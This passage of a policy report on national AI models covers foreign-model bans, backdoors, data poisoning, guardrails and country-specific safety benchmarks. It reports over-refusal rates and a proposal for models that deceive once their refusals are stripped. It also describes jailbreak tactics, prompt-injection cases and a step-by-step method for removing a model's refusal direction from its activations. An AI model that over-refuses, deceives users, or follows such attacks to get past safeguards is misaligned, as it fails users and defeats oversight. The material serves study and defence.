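| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Banned it in the public administration |
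| Netherlands | July 2025 | Banned civil servants from using the app |

The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, argued in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) that the trustworthiness of a country's legal environment directly affects that of the companies subject to it. A 2017 Chinese law obliges every organisation to support national intelligence work. Rules from 2021 give technology makers two days to report security flaws to a ministry and forbid them to tell foreigners. DeepSeek's app sends users' text to servers in China. NÚKIB also had evidence that a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security had been attacking a Czech foreign ministry network since 2022. The agency judged it "highly likely" that China would use DeepSeek's products for intelligence, and took the chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square as a further sign of state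 control.

China's Foreign Ministry urged South Korea not to "politicize" trade issues and said that Chinese companies obey local law wherever they operate, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. This does not quite answer NÚKIB, which was concerned that a company might also have to obey Chinese law.

Much of NÚKIB's argument would apply to any Chinese company, however well it behaved, and NÚKIB (2025) reached the same conclusion in September when it issued a broader warning about sending data to China. Part of the argument also applies to American companies, which US authorities can compel under the CLOUD Act to hand over data stored abroad. Officials who ban DeepSeek but use ChatGPT therefore need to explain why they treat them differently. One possible reason is judicial oversight. The South Australian Government told its agencies to guard against "extrajudicial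 directions from a foreign government", and NÚKIB complained that Chinese authorities can define espionage broadly without independent judicial review. Another is the record of attacks. These seem like good reasons for a Czech official to fear American access less than Chinese access, but not to ignore it. India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work.

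### Two weeks without Fable

The fear that American models could be withdrawn came true in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

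The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help someone operate "a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

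Whoever was right about the jailbreak, foreign users learned that being an ally did not guarantee access. Britain's safety institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but Britain still lost access to the model. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been cut off. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, called the American kill switch "no longer a hypothesis".

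Europeans disagreed about what to do next. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some researchers wanted a huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Contracts may not be enough. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based partly on a workshop held five days after the order, notes that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. It argues that without trust, promises of access matter less than mutual leverage. Hardin's account of trust would also predict that a supplier looks after its customers when it has something to lose. India can offer data and Brazil can offer energy, but many smaller countries have little that the United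 States wants.

A home-built model running on domestic machines would have kept working through those two weeks. Its developers might still need American chips to train the next version, and the US Commerce Department also controls chip exports.

### Which fears open weights remove

The Czech warning exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if they run locally and cannot communicate with the company's servers. In Australia, the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* makes a similar exception. Both exceptions make sense, because a local copy sends no text to China and DeepSeek cannot withdraw it. If DeepSeek stopped publishing new versions, though, the copy would gradually become outdated.

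Open weights do much less to prevent slanted answers. NÚKIB's exemption refers to models whose "entire source code" is public and analysable, but the code that runs a language model is a fairly short program and reveals almost nothing about what the model will say. That depends on the weights, which nobody can read like code. If the published weights produce evasive answers about Tiananmen Square when run in Hangzhou, they will also do so when run in Prague. The hospital could at least partly train the slant away, but only on topics it had thought to check.

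Users may not know they are relying on a foreign model. NÚKIB warned that other companies could build DeepSeek into their products, and that answers favouring Chinese narratives would then reach people who had never chosen a Chinese system.

### Hidden triggers

The hardest fear to dispel is that somebody has planted a backdoor in the model's weights. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, a date or the name of a ministry. It might then write insecure code or give false advice. Running the model on domestic servers does not remove the backdoor, and ordinary testing will probably miss it.

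Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible sequences. A tester who tried a billion of them at random would have about one chance in ten quadrillion of finding the right one. Good results on normal questions are also weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. It could still have a backdoor that responds to one input in a billion, and an attacker can choose when to use it.

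Testers can search for backdoors by trying likely triggers, such as political names, or by looking for unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations. These methods can find some backdoors, but a failed search does not prove that a model has none.

Planting a backdoor may also be fairly easy. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a simple backdoor that made it produce gibberish. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. A developer therefore cannot rely on a large amount of clean text to cancel the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents.

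A buyer who cannot rule out a trigger by testing has to judge whether anyone was likely to plant one, so the makers' motives matter most here. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) recalled first describing trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", which fits the buyer's position well. A Czech hospital has some reason to expect less ill will from a Czech developer than from a company under the authority of a state whose hackers have attacked the Czech foreign ministry. But the Czech developer probably trains on text from the open internet, where a stranger from any country could have left the 250 documents.

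## Guardrails inside and around a national model

Some people will ask any national model for things it should not provide, and a few will work hard to get them. Developers and operators respond with guardrails at several points, from the training data to the logs of the finished service. Some guardrails change the model's weights and others operate outside the model, so a person who downloads the weights gets only part of the protection built into an official chatbot.

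### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove dangerous or private text before pre-training, so that a model never learns it and will have difficulty explaining it. KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) describes two filters that the South Korean telecommunications company uses for its model, Mi:dm. One masks personal details, such as identity and account numbers, so that the model cannot memorise them. The other deletes sentences that contain hate speech, profanity, or sexual or politically sensitive expressions.

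These filters look for harmful sentences, but dangerous knowledge is often spread across harmless ones. For example, a model may combine facts from a chemistry textbook into instructions for a poison, even though the textbook contains no threats. Deleting too much is also a problem, because a model trained on text without insults may fail to recognise one. The label "politically sensitive" will also worry anyone who fears state influence, especially if the developer does not publish the training texts.

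KT sorts AI risks into 11 categories. Four concern harmful content, such as violence and self-harm; three concern social effects, such as political bias; and four concern law and rights, such as privacy and weapons. The company uses the same list to filter data, test models and configure its guard models. This makes the results easy to compare, but a risk missing from the list could go unnoticed at all three stages.

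A team that starts from foreign weights cannot use this guardrail, because someone else has already done the pre-training.

### Training on example questions and answers

Most safety training happens later, during instruction tuning, and it can change a model's behavior dramatically. The National Institute of Informatics, which leads the LLM-jp project, asked an early version of its model for a very brutal way to kill someone. The model replied "Of course!" and listed ten methods, but it refused after training on 900 safety examples.

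Those examples come from *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 1,800 questions that paid annotators wrote by hand, each with a suitable answer. The questions cover 56 kinds of harm, from helping criminals to encouraging emotional dependence on a chatbot. The researchers had not asked for Japanese topics, but 27% of the data has some culture-specific content. One question is a request for well-paid *yami-baito* (shady part-time jobs that can involve crime), which a translated English dataset would probably have missed.

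To measure the effect, the team tuned copies of a 13-billion-parameter LLM-jp model on about 132,000 general examples, with and without the safety examples. It then asked each copy 336 separate AnswerCarefully questions. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a safety violation and 4 or 5 an acceptable answer. A safe but useless reply got 3, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

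| Training examples | Safety violations | Acceptable answers | General usefulness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 44.5% | 43.6% | 3.64 |
| General, plus 1,464 safety examples | 27.4% | 59.5% | 3.84 |
| General, plus the same safety examples repeated 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% | 3.81 |

This is a large improvement from a small dataset, and it did not make the model less useful. But the same project built the model, wrote the examples and ran the test, and its test questions resembled its training questions. The exact percentages also depend on GPT-4, and the National Institute of Informatics found that automatic grading ranked models much as people did but gave too many top marks. Human graders did confirm that the training had helped. In August 2024, three annotators graded 12 systems on 183 questions, and LLM-jp came eighth with safety examples and last without them. *LLM-jp*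 (2024) reported an earlier version of the comparison and concluded that the team's models clearly needed more safety work.

AnswerCarefully's questions are also straightforward, unlike those of attackers. When the National Institute of Informatics had 20 people attack a model over several turns of conversation, 72 of the 116 attempts with recorded feedback succeeded. KT built a much larger test of about 30,000 prompts, nearly all in Korean, using 38 jailbreak tactics. One tactic asks the model to answer first as "Good Mi:dm" and then as "Bad Mi:dm", who ignores law and ethics. The attacks worked 36.7% of the time on KT's own Mi:dm 2.0 Base, 40.2% and 49.2% on two models from LG, and 41.8% on a small Llama model. KT correctly presents its result as the strongest among Korean models, although more than a third of the attacks succeeded.

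Mi:dm also refused about 13% of the harmless requests in another of KT's tests, while the other three models refused none. Developers call this over-refusal. For example, a model may refuse to tell a farmer how to poison rats.

Over-refusal depends partly on how developers reward the model during training. In *GuardrailモデルとRewardモデルを用いた llm-jp-4-8b の安全性アライメント*, Arai trained a small LLM-jp-4 model by having it write answers, scoring them automatically and making high-scoring answers more probable. When the scores came only from a guard model, the trained model refused 21.4% of harmless requests that looked like attacks. When Arai added a second scoring model that judged general quality, over-refusal fell to 2.0%, and only 4.2% of real attacks succeeded. GPT-5 judged the results, so these figures are not directly comparable with KT's.

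Safety training also requires someone to decide what a good answer is. The Swiss team behind Apertus wrote an 11-article Swiss AI Charter and asked survey respondents whether chatbots should follow each article. According to *Apertus* (2025), an average of 97.3% of those who took a side agreed. The team then used Qwen3-32B, a model from China's Alibaba, to score how well Apertus's answers followed the Charter, and trained Apertus towards high scores. The training therefore relied on a Chinese model's interpretation of Swiss principles. The team tested Qwen's scoring on answers that Qwen itself had made progressively worse, which is a weak test of whether its scores match how Swiss people would interpret the Charter.

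### System instructions

An operator can also write rules in plain language and place them before every conversation. *Apertus* recommends a prompt that describes what the model is and where it was trained, and summarizes the Charter. Such instructions cost almost nothing, and an operator can change them in minutes.

They are also easy to get around. The model receives the operator's rules and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, and only its training inclines it to give the rules priority. *AI's self-protection system*, from Kakao, the company behind South Korea's main messaging app, describes a 2022 case in which a user told an automated Twitter account to ignore its previous instructions, and it did. Another user got an American car dealer's chatbot to approve the sale of a car for $1.

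Stricter wording can cause other problems. LY Corporation, which runs the Line messaging app, warns that safety rules in the system prompt can interfere with a chatbot's main job and make it refuse too many requests.

### Guard models on inputs and outputs

A guard model is a second model that reads the user's input, the main model's output, or both. In a common design, described in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), the guard gives each text a risk score and the system blocks texts that score above a threshold. NII-LLMC (2025), the language model centre of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, points out that an operator can attach the same guard to many models without retraining them. Most of the guards NII-LLMC found for Japanese were closed commercial products.

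Kakao published three guards for Korean in May 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Kakao split the work because different risks require different information:

- Kanana Safeguard, with 8 billion parameters, looks for seven kinds of harmful content, such as hate and crime. It can read the reply as well as the question, because a question about secretly photographing a test paper may get a safe answer or a harmful one.
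- Kanana Safeguard-Siren reads only the user's message and looks for legal and policy risks. If someone asks whether to disinfect a wound with soju, a Korean spirit, the question alone is enough reason for a warning.
- Kanana Safeguard-Prompt looks for attempts to manipulate the model.

If a guard checks only the output, a bomb recipe may pass when the user has told the model to write "apple" instead of "bomb". Kakao had few Korean examples of attacks for building the guards, so it asked a language model to translate foreign ones, but some of the attacks worked on the model doing the translation.

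Kakao chose to let more attacks past its prompt guard so that it would block fewer innocent users, because another guard would still check the answer. The company also warns that "SAFE" means only that a text falls outside the guard's listed categories.

Kakao (2025) reported that Kanana Safeguard outperformed leading global guards in Korean on the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked texts that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard blocks:

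F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Because Kakao had published its guard, its competitor KT was able to compare it with KT's own guard, SafetyGuard, and Meta's Llama Guard 3. On KT's own set of 7,342 texts, SafetyGuard scored 98.4, Kakao's guard 93.5 and Meta's 82.1. On a public Korean set of 29,146 texts, SafetyGuard scored 97.8, Meta's guard 83.3 and Kakao's 80.2, even though Kakao's specialises in Korean. KT's set used the same risk categories as SafetyGuard, which gave SafetyGuard an advantage, so its lead on the public set is stronger evidence that it performs better.

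KT's guard also has foreign parts. KT subtracted the weights of an ordinary Llama model from those of Llama Guard 3, which was built from it, and added the difference to a Llama model that had been trained further in Korean. A team that built its main model this way would have failed South Korea's test of independence.

NTT Docomo Business built chakoshi, a guardrail for Japanese, by tuning Google's Gemma 2 on 5,163 examples (Arai, Matsui and colleagues, 2025). The developers wanted it to recognise indirect language, such as polite praise that is really a complaint about noise. On one of their two tests, chakoshi scored 0.97 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.78. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on the other.

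Operators can add their own rules to chakoshi in ordinary language, which might suit a town hall that wants its chatbot to avoid politics. After the researchers added a rule about personal financial advice, the guard caught 93% of 29 such questions, up from none. With a rule about emotional dependence on AI, it caught only 67% of 36. People also found some rules hard to apply, and the team could not agree on whether collecting stag beetles was cruelty to animals.

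The newer version has five separate filters, for personal data, banned keywords, attacks, harmful content, and off-topic or unsupported answers. *chakoshi Fine* (Arai, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 120 people did office tasks with a chatbot, half of them with the filters on. Both groups got 94% of the tasks right. The filters stopped 98% of attempts in a task designed to leak a password and wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate use. This was a better test than most because it measured whether the filters hindered users. But the developer ran the trial, and the 98% figure covers one simple kind of leak.

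A guard's score can vary greatly from one test dataset to another. The National Institute of Informatics tested a guard from Alibaba on two Japanese datasets, and the guard's F1 score was 0.64 on AnswerCarefully and 0.90 on the other.

### From test scores to real traffic

High F1 scores can also be misleading about live use, where harmful messages are rare. Suppose a national chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its guard catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

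| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 9,990 |
| Allowed through | 100 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,890 messages the guard blocks, only 900 (about 8%) are harmful, and the rest are harmless. Its F1 score is about 15% on this traffic, but would be about 94% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, like KT's.

The operator can raise the threshold for blocking a message. Suppose the guard then wrongly blocks only 0.1% of harmless messages but catches 80% of harmful ones. About 44% of blocked messages would now be harmful, but 200 harmful messages would get through instead of 100. The better setting depends on how serious the harm is. An operator might accept many false alarms to stop one set of instructions for making a nerve agent, but not to stop a rude joke.

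The trade-off is harder in a country with several languages. If the guard catches only 70% of harmful messages in a second language, 300 out of every 1,000 get through, three times as many as in the first. *WildGuardTestJP* (Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues) found that guards designed mainly for English did worse on Japanese. A country with several languages therefore has reason to ask for a separate figure for each.

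Real guards can be much worse than this imaginary one. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on requests in specialised fields, including law. On one set of legal requests, Amazon's guard caught 22% of the harmful ones and blocked 4% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 2 caught 89% but also blocked 93% of the harmless requests, which would make it useless for a public legal service.

A smaller or faster guard can work as well as a bigger or slower one. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared guards that write out their reasoning with guards that give only a verdict. Writing out the reasoning took about 100 times as much computing, changed the first verdict on only about 5% of inputs, and did not measurably improve accuracy. A guard with 395 million parameters matched one with 1.24 billion, which is encouraging for countries with small budgets.

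### A guard inside the model

A harmless question can become dangerous when paired with certain images. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, built a guard into the structure of several models that read both images and text. The guard sorts risks into about 20 categories, and the model gives reasons when it declines to help. When researchers showed one of these models, Safe LLaVA, a photograph of pickpockets and asked about their methods, it refused to answer. The Korean models they compared it with often explained the methods in detail.

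ETRI also made the test, HoliSafe-Bench, from about 1,700 images and more than 4,000 questions and answers. Safe LLaVA gave safe responses 93% of the time, and a version based on Alibaba's Qwen did so 97% of the time. Because ETRI ran its own test on its own models, other researchers would need to repeat it. ETRI published both the test and the models, so they can. To avoid teaching the models to refuse everything, the researchers included ordinary examples in the training data that called for an answer. *HoliSafe* (2026) reports that making these examples about half of the data gave a good balance.

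South Korea's science ministry funded this work. The best-scoring model belongs to the Qwen family, as does the encoder that led to Naver losing its place in the national contest.

### Limits on tools and accounts

Chatbots increasingly use tools, such as web browsers, email and payment systems, so they can take harmful actions as well as give harmful answers. Refusals that a model learned in conversation may not carry over to tool use. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text fail to refuse when they use tools.

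In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text. One company that entered a Japanese government competition for AI safety used this method to make a browsing agent send gift vouchers to a third party. Another entrant, Trend Micro, uses a second model to compare each tool request with what the user asked for, and blocks requests that do not match. Trend Micro reported in its entry, published by NEDO, the public agency running the competition, that this check detected 99.3% of attacks in existing test sets. An attacker who knows how the check works may get past it more often.

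Simple permissions are more dependable, though they limit what a system can do. If a farming chatbot can read weather data but has no access to bank accounts, no jailbreak will make it transfer money.

Operators can also limit accounts by capping the number of messages, asking for identification or banning people who attack the model. A determined attacker can open several accounts or borrow one. Identity checks make this harder, but on a national chatbot they could also give the state a record of who asked what, which a journalist investigating a ministry would fear.

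### Monitoring after release

Attackers keep inventing new methods, so operators have to keep updating their guards. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed guard that developers improved using harmful messages it had let through. For example, some users had rewritten dangerous requests in classical Chinese, a literary style far from anything in the guard's training. The developers taught it to look for the intention behind the archaic wording.

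They also taught it to catch "territorial-sovereignty misinformation", meaning false claims about which country a territory belongs to. Governments disagree about many borders, so a guard that enforces one answer can easily become a tool of foreign policy. An update like this leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so people who had examined only those weights would miss it.

Harmful messages that a guard misses are hard to find. In the example above, 100 of them are among the 989,110 messages that the guard allowed through. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would expect to find about one. Operators therefore rely on users' complaints, red teaming and searches for known patterns, all of which tend to miss new attacks. Any of these checks also requires somebody to read or scan citizens' conversations.

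### What publishing the weights undoes

Many national programmes require or encourage developers to publish their models' weights. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the service built around it.

| Guardrail | What a person with the weights can do |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Teach the model the missing material, or paste it into a question |
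| Safety training | Train the refusals away, or remove them from the model's calculations |
| System instructions | Leave them out |
| Guard models | Run the main model without them |
| Limits on tools and accounts | Connect any tools and skip the accounts |
| Monitoring | Use the model where the developer cannot see |

Removing trained-in refusals takes some skill but little money. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of tampering, notes that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals. Inexpensive methods train a small add-on and leave most of the model's weights unchanged.

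Other attacks do not require harmful answers as training data. As a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The attacker averages these over a batch of harmful requests and over a batch of harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction *r* that often corresponds to refusing. The attacker then replaces each activation *x* with *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*, which removes the part of *x* that points along *r*. The model then refuses much less often but keeps most of its abilities.

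Safety tests on the official model therefore say little about what a fraudster can do with an altered copy.

Openness also has benefits. A bank or hospital can inspect the model, run it privately and add a guard suited to its work. Users can also remove unjustified refusals. Shisa.AI, a company that adapts open models for Japanese, targeted refusals that reflected the interests of a particular state or organisation. According to its entry in the NEDO competition, it cut them from 32.2% to 2.8% of a specially designed set of questions, while the model's general score rose. This helps users who want a direct answer about Tiananmen Square, but similar methods can remove a refusal to explain how to make a bomb.

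### Safeguards that resist removal

Researchers are trying to make guardrails harder to remove without giving up the benefits of open weights. Some train a model to refuse at many points in its answer, so an attacker has more to remove. Others repeatedly disable the refusals during training, so the model has to learn to refuse in other ways. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews these methods and finds that attacks have broken several of them. One defence, ART, let 49% to 68% of attacks through against some variants in its developers' own tests. Governments should not rely on these methods to stop a patient attacker, though they may delay a careless one.

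*Fool's Gold* assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing a model's refusals, and proposes making the model give deceptive answers to dangerous questions once they are gone. This might waste a bomb-maker's time, but the government would be deliberately publishing a model designed to deceive under certain conditions, which is similar to the backdoors that foreign buyers fear. A researcher who altered the model for a legitimate purpose might also have trouble telling whether its answers were true.

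Filtering the training data looks more promising for the most dangerous subjects, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than just unlock it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing texts related to biological weapons before pre-training. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through as many as 300 million tokens of further training, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering also works poorly for harms that need no special knowledge, such as convincing fraudulent emails, because a model can learn to write them from ordinary polite correspondence, which a developer cannot remove entirely.

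This gives countries a safety reason to train from scratch, which South Korea's contest required for other reasons. Japan is taking a different approach to the same dangers. *LLM勉強会 安全性WGの取り組み* (Suzuki, 2026) lists the LLM-jp safety group's projects, which include a guardrail and a dataset on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. If the guardrail is a separate guard model, people who download LLM-jp will be able to run it without the guardrail.

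For now, most national models probably add little to the danger of misuse. An attacker who wants help with a weapon can download a stronger Chinese model and remove its safeguards instead. National models may help criminals more with local-language fraud, where fluent Korean or Tamil matters more than advanced science. But South Korea's new programme aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models. If it succeeds and the developers publish the weights, they will have to assume that anything dangerous the model learned in pre-training is available to everyone.

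## Safety tests written for one country

English safety benchmarks are unlikely to cover local forms of fraud. In South Korea, for example, many tenants pay their landlord a very large deposit, known as jeonse, instead of monthly rent, and some landlords never return it. A model could score well on an English benchmark and still help a landlord draft a dishonest jeonse contract. Researchers in South Korea, India and Japan have therefore written safety benchmarks for their own countries.

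### What translation misses

The easiest way to make a Korean safety test is to translate an English one. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) started with MM-SafetyBench, an English benchmark for models that read both images and text. Only 8–10% of its questions had cultural content to adapt. Most of the others concerned dangers that are the same everywhere, such as bombs.

Adapting the few cultural questions led to somewhat more harmful answers. A small Qwen model gave harmful answers to 40.1% of questions with Korean references, compared with 37.4% of plain translations. The researchers also report a larger rise, from 29.4% to 38.2%, but this seems to include the effect of switching from English to Korean.

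The bigger problem is that an English test leaves out some questions entirely. In one of the researchers' examples, a model falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising of 1980. Translating an English test would not have revealed that error, because the test would have had no question about the uprising.

The language itself can also create weaknesses. Japanese writers can put the same word in Chinese characters, either of two syllabaries or Latin letters. Kojima (小島), Ito (伊藤) and colleagues (2026), in *日本語AI安全性を測るためのJailbreakベンチマークづくり*, suggest that a model sees enough text in pre-training to understand unusual spellings, but that the examples in its safety training mostly use standard ones. It may therefore understand a request that it has not learned to refuse. This is still a hypothesis, but it is easy to test.

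Safety tests in English remain common even for models from countries where most people speak another language. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi. In their chat safety test, the developers scored 16,458 answers per model across 88 tasks, all in English.

### How Korean researchers built AssurAI

A safety benchmark needs a list of risks, a set of questions, people to check the questions, a judge for the answers and a rule for turning judgements into a score. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how universities, a state-backed standards association (TTA) and two companies built one for Korean.

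Specialists in AI, education and psychology chose 35 risks. They adapted 30 from AIR 2024, an international list drawn from government rules and company policies, and five from a list made at MIT. The Korean content therefore had to come mainly from the questions. Five research laboratories wrote the first 10% by hand. Crowd workers at the data company Selectstar wrote the rest, using these as patterns, and three people labelled each item independently. Experts from other universities looked for mistakes and bias. Kakao tried the questions on its commercial models, and the team used the results to improve the dataset.

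The finished benchmark has 11,480 items: 9,560 for text and the rest for images, video and sound. Some are plain questions, while others are role-play requests or conversations that lead the model towards a dangerous subject over several turns. The text items include 900 on privacy but only 100 on discouraging people from voting, so a simple average over all items would give privacy nine times the weight.

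In the team's trial, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, an American model, rated each answer from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). The average scores were 3.90 for LG's EXAONE 3.5, 3.87 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 3.79 for a model from France's Mistral and 3.30 for Meta's Llama 3.1. The first three did not differ significantly, so by these ratings the Korean model was about as safe as the Chinese and French ones, even though Koreans had written the test for Korean conditions.

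### KSAFE-MM and the use of models as test writers

KT and Korea University relied much more on automation to build KSAFE-MM, which tests models with pictures as well as text. They began with 98 social issues from a survey of Korean concerns and with posts from DCInside, a large Korean forum. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned this material into 550 topics, and human reviewers discarded 17. A Qwen model wrote questions about pictures related to the topics, another Qwen model drew new pictures, and KT's Mi:dm model rewrote each question as ten different jailbreaks.

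Most of the resulting 14,135 items are jailbreak versions of the same 1,135 questions. These questions are specific to Korea, and each has ten jailbreak versions, which makes 12,485 items including the originals. The other 1,650 items are adapted general questions.

Kim and colleagues tested 12 models. The table shows seven of them on the Korea-specific part.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmful answers | Refusals |
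|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X THINK (Naver) | South Korea | 10.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | United States | 14.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | China | 23.3% | 25.9% |
| VARCO-VISION-2.0 | South Korea | 28.6% | 26.8% |
| Ministral-3 8B | France | 32.6% | 6.0% |
| A.X-4.0-VL-Light (SK Telecom) | South Korea | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | United States | 48.6% | 13.3% |

One Korean model ranked first of the 12, and another ranked tenth. Results for the three Korean models vary so widely that a buyer can infer almost nothing about a model's safety on Korean questions from the fact that it was built in Korea.

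Naver's model did well partly because it refused often. Most of the questions in KSAFE-MM are harmful, so refusing is often right, but Kim and colleagues found that the models that refused most on it also tended to refuse harmless requests on a separate test. SK Telecom's model refused too little.

The percentages depend heavily on the judges. GPT-5 nano and a large Qwen model each judged every answer, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful if either model flagged it. If they had required both to flag it, the average share of harmful answers across the 12 models would have fallen from 30.9% to 13.8%. The best and worst models were the same under either rule, so the top and bottom of the ranking are fairly reliable. In a check of 300 answers, the automatic verdict matched the human annotators' verdict 81.3% of the time.

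The researchers also gave the judges their instructions in English, because judgements made with Korean instructions tended to be oversimplified. For example, when a model answered a question about manipulating photographs, the judge rated the reply unsafe with English instructions but safe with Korean ones. It seems that Korean benchmarks may need to use English instructions for their judges for now.

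KT says that developers can use this method to build local tests quickly without cultural experts, and hopes that KSAFE-MM will become a common standard, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. The evidence for doing without experts is thin. In Korea, native speakers checked the items, and three outside Korean researchers then reviewed a sample of 110. The researchers judged all 110 culturally appropriate and 92% harmful, but agreed with one another about harm only 74% of the time. For the Japanese pilot version, the team had Gemini check the 1,100 questions. A model with mistaken assumptions about Japan may approve questions that contain the same mistakes.

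### India's test of caste, religion, region and tribe

In India, the most obvious gap in Western tests is caste. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents INDIC-BIAS, a benchmark from the research centre AI4Bharat that covers 85 groups: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional identities and 19 tribes. People from different regions and communities compiled stereotypes they had encountered themselves, and five sociologists removed neutral statements, such as "Sikhs wear turbans". GPT-4o then helped expand about 1,800 topics into 20,000 scenarios, which people checked.

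Each scenario has a blank where the testers insert the name of a group. In the simplest task, a model is given two stories about a pickpocket, identical except that he is Hindu in one and Muslim in the other, and picks the more plausible one. In another, the model is given only the names of two groups and picks the one whose member is more likely to win a scholarship. The third task is open writing, such as advice to an employee who keeps arriving late. A second model compares the advice given to members of different groups.

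The researchers turn the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Under the standard formula, if groups A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the expected chance that the model picks A is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means the model would pick A about 91% of the time. The researchers compare each group's position in good stories, such as being hired, with its position in bad ones, such as being fired. If a model associates a group more with the bad stories, they count this as a negative bias.

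The tests showed consistent negative biases against marginalised groups such as Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable, across the 14 models. Asking a model to explain its choice did not always reduce the bias. In open-ended writing, some models reproduced stereotypes more than 70% of the time.

The first two tasks are somewhat artificial, because the model has to choose a group even though the sensible answer is that neither is more likely. The open writing task is closer to what a citizen would see. INDIC-BIAS is also open source, so anyone could use it to check Jain and Thakur's argument that models trained in India can be less biased. Comparing Sarvam's and BharatGen's models with foreign ones would be a fair and relatively inexpensive test.

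### A volunteer project in Japan

Japan's JAI-Trust began in autumn 2025, after developers and researchers at a symposium agreed they needed a shared benchmark. About 60 people attended the first meeting. Satoshi Sekine (関根, 2026), the project's leader, reports that the National Institute of Informatics paid for most of the first year and that Japan's AI Safety Institute took the project under its name in fiscal 2026. By May, 122 active volunteers from companies, universities and government were working in ten groups, on subjects from farming advice to robots.

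A group led by Hiroaki Sugiyama (杉山, 2026) of the telecommunications company NTT studies how conversations with AI can harm children. Sugiyama points out that the same answer can be fine for an adult and bad for a child. A list of filling, low-calorie foods is ordinary dieting advice, but it could harm the 14-year-old girl in the group's example, who is starving herself and hiding it from her parents.

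The group wrote 120 such cases and two questions for each. People then wrote three answers to every question: one that ignored the child's situation, one that took it into account, and one in the voice of an adult the child knows. Two trained raters scored each answer on six qualities, including emotional support and avoidance of risk. The first kind of answer scored lowest and the third highest, as the group had hoped.

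The group also asked seven leading models to score the answers. The two human raters' scores correlated at 0.65 to 0.72, while a typical model's scores correlated with the human scores at only about 0.5. Averaging the seven models' scores raised the correlation, and on the safety of an answer's content, the average agreed with the human scores almost as well as a second human did.

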